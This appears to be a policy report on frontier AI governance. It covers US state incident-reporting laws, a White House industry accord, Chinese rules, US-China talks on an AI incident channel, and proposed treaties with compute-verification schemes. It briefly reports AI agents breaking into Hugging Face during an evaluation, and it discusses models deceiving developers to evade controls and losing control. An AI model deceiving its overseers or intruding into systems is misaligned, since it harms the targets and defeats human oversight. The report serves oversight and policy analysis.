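California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition might therefore not cover one of the year's most serious AI incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an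 evaluation but apparently injured nobody.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators considered bills on frontier AI in 2026, but the AI rules already in force there are narrower. For example, they forbid employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and bar AI from providing therapy.

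These laws are vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. According to Khan, OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would extend the states' protections to the whole country, though it might also freeze them at their present level.

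The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. California can slow developers within its borders, but it cannot offer to do so in exchange for Chinese restraint. Only the federal government can negotiate that exchange, and it has no frontier AI law of its own to offer.

### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted much of the one-page text, which sets out four layers of control for each company:

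1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, found the wording evasive. The official noted in Homeland Security Newswire that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only in promising to meet regularly and set standards.

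The accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. This is a promise, but a company could keep it with little effort. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it.

US law requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. By that standard, the accord might be effective in a company that takes it seriously, but outsiders would struggle to verify it because the reports go to the company's own board. It would be even harder to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act against a company that advertised an audit it never had, since American law prohibits deceptive claims to consumers, but it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not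 "robust".

Trump also signed the accord, but all four layers are duties of the companies, so the United States promises nothing in it to its own citizens or to other governments. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. If they became law, an outside audit with a common method and a legal penalty would be a fairly significant national commitment.

### Chinese rules

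China has regulated AI service by service. Under the Generative AI Measures and related rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. No American law provides such a check before release, and Chinese regulators can stop a product.

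The assessment is mainly about content. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and listed 31 risks. The risks include subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate answers, but not loss of control over a model. The Generative AI Measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's AI Act, they do not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

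Other Chinese texts address frontier risks more directly, but they are not binding. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The American companies did much the same at the White House in 2026.

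Each country would have reason to doubt the other's restraint. American companies publish more about how they manage catastrophic risks, but the federal government cannot compel them to do much about those risks. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it does not publish the results of its assessments, and foreigners cannot tell how strictly it applies the rules to a national champion.

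### Two positions on global rules

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump was firmer still at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), he told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", but also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

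Trump has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China win the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said hackers were using. An international regulator would also give foreign governments, some of them authoritarian, influence over American companies. These are serious concerns, but China can also argue that staying ahead is its best defence against American models, and the two countries cannot both be in the lead.

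China has called for more cooperation on AI. In July, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025.

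Poorer countries stand to gain from models they can download and adapt for free. But *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, doubted that China was offering any restraint in return. It described Beijing as content to sound principled about governance "while conceding nothing on capability".

China's emphasis on open models is also hard to reconcile with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards. Bessent said in May that he wanted talks with China to help keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as Quartz (2026) reported. An agreement with that aim would have to restrict some of the open releases that China promotes abroad.

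Neither government signed a call by other leaders in September for common standards and a possible UN body on frontier AI.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI for two years.

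According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the earlier dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States treated it as a specialised matter of national security and technology. Bessent said in May that the new talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but in July the governments still had not settled the date, participants or agenda. Quartz reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

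In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who both handle economic policy, held about eight hours of talks in New York. They discussed how their governments could notify each other of AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* added that officials had also discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave the Chinese text. Both lists included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication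 as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

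Chinese state media were more cautious. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This account does not mention guardrails or an understanding on military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
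| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Limits on AI (November) | The presidents will create joint guardrails | The countries should coordinate against safety risks |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans should always be involved | No specific agreement mentioned |

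The Chinese foreign ministry's polite comment on American wording, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, shows that two governments can announce the same outcome without agreeing on its subject. The difference is only stylistic if "super intelligence" means all AI, but if the term means only the most advanced systems, an incident involving an ordinary model might fall under China's version of the dialogue but not the American one. Business Standard reported that on 29 September Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days, so the two presidents were said to have adopted the term before the American government had defined it.

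The joint guardrails also look like a reversal for Trump. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He announced the guardrails one day after telling APEC that he opposed globalist regulation. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. But joint guardrails that limited American developers would still conflict with his promise not to let anyone control the technology.

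Meanwhile, the competition continued. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The department was trying to slow Chinese AI whether or not China agreed. It is harder for Beijing to trust an offer of mutual caution from a government that is also trying to keep China behind.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of that meeting because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

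### What "involved" would mean for a weapon

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The valley drone, which chooses by itself which tanks to attack, shows the difference. If the understanding covers every military decision, a person might have to take part in each attack, and the drone could not work as designed. If it covers only major operations, the drone is allowed, because an officer launched it and attacking one tank is not a major operation. The narrower version fits American policy better, since the Pentagon permits autonomous weapons in its directive and expects more of them in its April 2026 doctrine.

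Even the broad version only requires a person to be "involved", which could mean approving a strike or merely watching a screen. If China confirmed it, either version would still go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation, because it would cover conventional warfare and not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

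### A channel without a shared definition

The incident channel is the most practical of the year's results. It would mainly serve to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned that the major powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily misinterpret a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers and might have suspected the US government.

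The September announcement gave no opening date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. The Tribune compared the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and argued that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. It warned that without a threshold, nobody will know when to use the new channel.

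The 1963 memorandum that set up the US-Soviet hotline provided for its use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. The two governments first used it in a crisis in 1967, during a conventional war in the Middle East. When Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. A channel can therefore help a government that wants to explain itself, even without an agreed threshold for using it.

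The AI channel cannot make a reluctant government talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in a separate 1971 agreement, which required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. So far, the AI channel neither defines which incidents call for contact nor requires either government to make it.

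A definition would also help each side to interpret silence. Imagine that a Chinese power company finds an American AI agent in its network, and Beijing thinks a malfunction and an attack equally likely. With a clear definition, Washington might report 90 per cent of real malfunctions. It might also lie and report a malfunction after 30 per cent of attacks. These numbers are invented, but they show how the channel would work:

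- If Washington calls, the chance of a malfunction rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.
- If it does not call, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent.

Without a definition, American officials might fail to recognise half of the malfunctions they would otherwise have reported, and so report only 45 per cent of all malfunctions. Beijing would then learn little either way, because a call would raise its estimate of the chance of a malfunction to only 60 per cent, and silence would lower it to 44 per cent.

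But a definition also makes an honest failure to report more dangerous. If Washington stayed silent because it did not know about the malfunction, Beijing would be nearly certain that it was under attack. This could easily happen, because OpenAI took about a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A sensible agreement would therefore let either government ask the other about an incident, and would allow time to investigate before the government that asked drew conclusions from the other's silence.

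Experts have begun working on shared terms. At unofficial talks, Chinese and American participants discussed how to rank AI risks and what "loss of control" means, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, including joint exercises and a dialogue on terminology. These steps seem achievable because they would not require either country to slow down, but for the same reason they would do little to prevent incidents.

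### Treaty or two national statements?

The September results are a political commitment, since both governments announced the same dialogue and channel, but they are much closer to two national statements than to a treaty. Each government published a text in its own terms, and neither text contains a duty that one government could accuse the other of breaching.

Governments can create a treaty without meaning to. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. Those minutes were a single document recording what both sides had accepted, and Trump and Xi do not appear to have signed anything comparable on AI.

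The November understanding on military AI is weaker than September's results because China has not confirmed it, so it remains one government's account of a conversation. As treasury secretary, Bessent also cannot bind the United States on military matters by his own declaration.

An agreement can be useful without being legally binding. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed memoranda, which are not treaties, setting out specific procedures for giving notice of major military activities and for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. A similar memorandum on AI incidents could define what counts as an incident, set deadlines and name the officials who must answer a call. It would be easier to achieve than a treaty and would add more than a treaty that only repeated the September announcement.

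### What each side of the bargain is worth

Because the United States and China have no treaty on frontier AI, neither has an obligation to the other to limit its development, and neither can inspect what the other's companies are doing. Their existing understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor could let the dialogue lapse without having to withdraw from a treaty.

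If the two-state understandings disappeared, little would change at first, since the channel has not been shown to work and the guardrails have no published content. In the next crisis, however, the two governments might have to improvise. Repealing the domestic rules would have a more immediate effect. Californians would lose published safety plans and incident reports, and Chinese regulators would lose their pre-release check on chatbots. Dropping the White House accord would matter less, unless the companies have changed their practices because of it.

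Even an excellent treaty between the two countries would need more domestic law than the United States has now. A duty to notify China of a serious incident would be of little use if the US government learned about the incident from the news. California's incident reports go first to a state office, and they might reach the federal government too late or not at all. To warn China reliably about a runaway model, the US government would need a federal law requiring the developer to notify federal officials.

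## Proposed treaties on frontier AI: what they would leave to national governments

The United States and China have not agreed to limit what their companies build, but other governments and some researchers want such limits. Two proposed treaties are detailed enough to show who would do what. One would have national institutes decide whether each large model may go ahead. The other would ban large training runs and create an international agency to supervise the world's AI chips.

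### What governments have asked for since Bletchley

After the Bletchley summit of 2023, governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The summits' declarations are political commitments and set no limits on models. The most useful result of the summits is probably a group of national safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models. Several governments agreed in Seoul to link these institutes in a network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and cites research that found five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out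 that the British institute tests models by agreement with developers, not under a law.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more specific text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
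2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The list published that day had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Reports give different totals, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives a total of 22 leaders. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) lists Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories include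 Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and other leaders can still join.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Some of them do support international action. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November, France launched its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

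The September call is not binding and does not define which capabilities would count as a threshold. Its signatories asked for mandatory testing, which needs national law because a company can test its own models but only a government can require all its competitors to do the same. They also asked for an institution to verify what states do, which would almost certainly need a treaty.

### A treaty that relies on national institutes

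Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals researchers had made since 2023 and outlined a "conditional AI safety treaty". The condition applies to developers, not to the states' commitments to one another. A company may train a model above a compute threshold only while auditors are satisfied that the risk is acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues still thought the treaty would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

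The paper leaves it to the safety institutes to set a threshold for training compute and revise it as training methods improve. The thresholds in the proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

For a company planning a training run above the threshold, the treaty would work roughly like this:

1. The company's cloud provider checks who its customer is and reports how much computing power the customer uses to a national authority.
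2. Accredited private auditors examine how the company protects its models from theft, how it manages risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously.
3. A safety institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings.
4. The institute may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
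5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the government must ensure that the company pauses development.

Ideally, the same rules would cover military models. Some other proposals would let an international laboratory train models that nobody else may train, but Scholefield and colleagues made no such exception.

The third step is the least certain because researchers do not yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Most models would probably pass if an institute had to prove them dangerous, but perhaps none would if developers had to prove them safe. Scholefield and colleagues wrote that institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts most of the burden on developers but leaves open how much evidence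 is enough.

The outline also leaves open what happens when institutes disagree. Suppose the American institute approves an American model, but its Chinese counterpart, which has seen only a summary of the tests, does not. Since each state is responsible for enforcing the treaty on its own territory, the American government would probably follow its own institute. China could object but would have no clear way to stop the training run.

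### A treaty that bans large training runs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if built with present methods. According to its introduction, the draft is an illustration by people who are not experts in international law, and many of its numbers are guesses.

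The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft prohibits the steps that might lead to it. A new International Superintelligence Agency would apply these rules:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The government reports the run in advance, and the agency may refuse, monitor or pause it |
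| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless two thirds of the agency's council approve an exception |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same exception |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. By the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. Nobody could train another model large enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. But companies could apparently keep running the large models they already have, because the draft bans training and does not mention ordinary use of existing models.

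The draft centers on supervising chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. The agency would monitor these sites continuously, track new chips from the factory, and receive 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. If it could not determine what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

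The agency would also ban or monitor research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. In the United States, this would raise constitutional questions about free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from the parties. If there were credible evidence that any state, whether or not it had joined the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, the parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military attacks on its hardware.

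The draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and many governments deny that it allows strikes against a threat that is still developing. The parties would promise not to treat such a strike as a provocation, but that promise would not bind states outside the treaty, and a strike on one with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. The draft defends the clause on the grounds that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Readers who accept this may find the clause reasonable, but for anyone who considers the danger much smaller or less certain, it would add a serious risk of war.

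Leaving the treaty would also be difficult. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. After it left, the other parties could still attack it if they had evidence that it was building superintelligence.

The draft does address two common weaknesses of treaties, national vetoes and slow rule changes. The agency's council would decide most matters by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have permanent seats but no veto, whereas the Soviet Union had a veto over complaints about biological weapons. The agency's director could also change a compute limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would require governments to give an international official more power over their industry than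 most have given their own regulators.

### Who would do the work

| Task | Conditional treaty | Draft ban |
|---|---|---|
| Set and revise the compute limit | National safety institutes | International agency |
| Test models | National institutes or other public bodies | International agency |
| Audit security and risk management | Accredited private auditors | No separate audit |
| Track computing power | Cloud providers report to a national authority | Governments register chips and the agency monitors them |
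| Inspect sites | Possibly an international body | International agency |
| Halt a training run | National government | National government, if necessary on the agency's order |
| Punish companies or researchers | National government | National government |
| Respond to a state that cheats | Not specified | The agency's council or individual parties |

Even the agency in the draft ban could not fine a company or arrest anyone. Each party would have to create or empower a domestic agency to explain the research bans to scientists, penalise violations, and give people who made a banned discovery by accident a secure way to report it. Parliaments would have to pass laws setting the penalties. Governments would also have to locate the chips, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and offer them asylum.

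The conditional treaty leaves more to national governments, including deciding whether a model is safe. Governments might accept it more readily, but it would reassure rivals less, because each would have to trust the other's institute to be honest and competent.

### Checking a limit on training compute

Two rival states might agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such rules into two tasks. The first is to verify that the computing each party has declared is what that party says it is, and the second is to verify that no party has undeclared large-scale computing.

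Each government would first declare the number, type and location of the AI chips on its territory. Its rival could check the declaration against customs data and the manufacturers' records. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023). Ansari judged that trade data could already be analysed and that a full chip registry would be possible soon, with some engineering but no new research. Chips sold before a registry existed would be harder to account for.

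Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Inspectors might later be able to verify the chips' locations remotely. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

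The inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft ban uses for counting. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for a training run, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips could do this in three days. A cluster of 16 would need about five years, which helps to explain why the draft exempts clusters of that size or smaller.

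In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. To rule out a banned run during that month, inspectors would need to account for more than 90 per cent of those hours. Over a longer period the share would need to be even larger, because the unexplained hours add up. Inspectors could account for the hours by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers both sides trust, or by checking whether the site's power use and the data passing between its chips match the declaration.

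Much of the technology for this third step does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy at sites where the operator cooperates, but nobody has shown that it works as well elsewhere. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence. Ansari cited estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. Until then, the surest check may be the crude one in the draft ban, which is to switch the chips off and monitor that they stay off.

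Finally, each side would look for sites the other had not declared. Satellites can detect heat from large data centres, electricity records show unusual demand, and intelligence agencies have their own sources. Employees may also come forward if a treaty protects them. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the quickest methods to set up, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their government. Under the draft ban, a government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Scher and Thiergart thought tracking every chip from the factory would be more reliable than trying to find secret data centres.

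### What a regulator needs and what a treaty body needs

| Step | National regulator | Treaty body | Ready for a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Company records, with penalties for false statements | A registry that others can compare with factory and customs records | Partly |
| Inspect sites | A legal power of entry | Each state's consent to foreign inspectors | Yes, technically |
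| Check workloads | Usage data from cloud providers and reports from developers | Evidence that is reliable even if the government helps to mislead inspectors | No |
| Look for hidden sites | Energy, customs and tax records | Intelligence, satellites, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections | Partly |

A national regulator usually deals with companies that want to stay in business, and it can demand their records, question their staff and prosecute them for lying. A treaty body may have to deal with a government that controls the records, staff and prosecutors. Ansari compared 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty body needs most are generally the least mature. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits a treaty and which inspectors can use today.

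These ratings are rough because they come from one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari also warned that governments can require special features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them, which might last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. If work on self-counting chips had begun in the spring of 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

Scher and Thiergart, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, were more hopeful. They agreed that most technical methods need years of research but thought that physical access could often replace them. The two assessments are compatible, because the less a treaty body can learn from hardware, the more its inspectors need to see in person. It remains uncertain how much inspection governments would tolerate. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres that may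 also serve its armed forces, and China would have to do the same for American inspectors.

The level of the limit also matters, because Baker and colleagues studied how to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's threshold and 15 times the draft ban's limit. Baker and colleagues' cautious optimism therefore supports a treaty with a limit near the EU's figure better than it supports the draft ban.

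### Passing national laws first

Governments can legislate now while they negotiate a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues listed measures that a country can introduce immediately, including security audits, identity checks by cloud providers and compulsory incident reports. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, wants governments to start with existing laws. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European AI law and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI").

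Most of the measures on Scholefield and colleagues' list would mainly produce information, which a government needs before it can make a treaty declaration. If it does not know who owns the large chip clusters on its territory, it cannot truthfully tell anyone else. A law that slows development does have a real drawback, because a government that restrains its own companies first may have less to offer in later negotiations and may give its rivals an advantage.

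National laws can also converge without a treaty. Ansari described the Financial Action Task Force as a model. Its members agree on common standards against money laundering, write them into their own laws and review each other's compliance.

### Rules that tighten when others join

A legislature could pass a mild rule that takes effect now and a strict one that takes effect only when named rivals adopt the same rule. For example, American law could immediately start requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and require a licence for those runs once China did too. This would suit governments that are willing to be careful but afraid to do so alone, as in the assurance game.

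If each country's licensing rule takes effect only when the other's is already in effect, neither will ever start, even if both parliaments have passed one. The drafters can avoid this by making each rule conditional on the other country adopting a matching law, and by setting a common starting date for both.

Conditional AI laws would also have to say who decides whether the condition holds. An AI law should name the states that matter and the evidence that counts, unlike the American ban on nuclear tests, which lapsed when India tested. It should also keep the mild rule in force if the strict one lapses. These provisions would not help much in a prisoners' dilemma, where each state does better by defecting whatever the others do.

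### Recognising each other's audits

Safety institutes may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models developed in their own countries, because those tests require access to secrets. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expected that institutes would have to accept each other's results. A French regulator could then approve a Canadian model based on a Canadian test, and the developer would not have to show its model to a dozen governments.

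But the Canadian institute might be lenient with a Canadian company, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result. Institutes could reduce both problems by agreeing on test methods, inviting foreign observers and repeating a sample of each other's tests. The joint British and American tests show that close allies can work this way. Rivals would need stronger guarantees, such as secure hardware that runs only tests both sides have approved and reveals nothing else about the model. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this hardware soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government. Mutual recognition will probably spread among allies long before it includes both the United States and China.

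### Making market access depend on safety

Middle powers (influential countries that do not lead in AI) cannot order American or Chinese companies to stop training a model, but they can refuse to let those companies sell it in their markets. A proposal by Robert Trager and others, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would create an International AI Organisation to certify whole countries. A certified country would have to meet international safety standards and restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet them.

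The signatories of the September call could begin without the United States or China. Together they would have more buying power than the EU, which already uses its market as an incentive. They also control part of the supply chain, since ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Trade has a fairly good record as an incentive. Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, but that treaties on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms had better results.

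The United States might respond with tariffs, and a country that shuts out the best models deprives its own companies and hospitals of them. Acting as a group spreads the cost of retaliation and makes exclusion more expensive for the developer, but members still lose access to the models. Their threat to exclude a developer is therefore credible only if they can buy adequate models elsewhere or if compliance costs the developer little. The group could probably obtain tests and incident reports, but it is much less likely to make a company abandon its most valuable project. Its rules would also have the same gaps as the AI Act for military models and models that are not sold.

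### The case for several layers

Ansari proposed combining these approaches in three layers. National regulation would come first, using cloud records, identity checks and licences. Bilateral agreements would follow, with export controls and ways to track chips. A multilateral treaty with inspectors and special hardware would come last. The main argument for this order is that the first layer can work now, whereas the third may take most of a decade.

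Governments might stop after the first layer, because it demands the least. Ansari cited nuclear arms control as a precedent for moving from bilateral agreements to a multilateral treaty, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first American-Soviet treaties limiting strategic weapons. Diplomats can work on several layers at once, and Koh and Walton's call for urgent international legal efforts is a reason to do so. Negotiators could settle definitions, inspection rights and the rules for declaring chips while engineers are still developing the hardware. Governments could not then use the lack of hardware as a reason to postpone an agreement, and the hardware would strengthen the existing agreement once it was ready.

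### If states adopted either draft

Without the conditional treaty, safety institutes could still test models wherever developers agreed or national law required it. But no government would have an obligation to other governments to pause, even if the results were alarming, and none could ask to see how a rival's data centres were being used. Once the treaty was in force and the parties had shown that they complied, they could drop any national moratorium on the same models with little loss. They would have to keep their institutes, licensing powers and courts, because the treaty would work through them. They would also need national rules for models below the threshold and for incidents after release. Scholefield and colleagues recommended incident reporting as preparation for a treaty but did not include it in the treaty's provisions.

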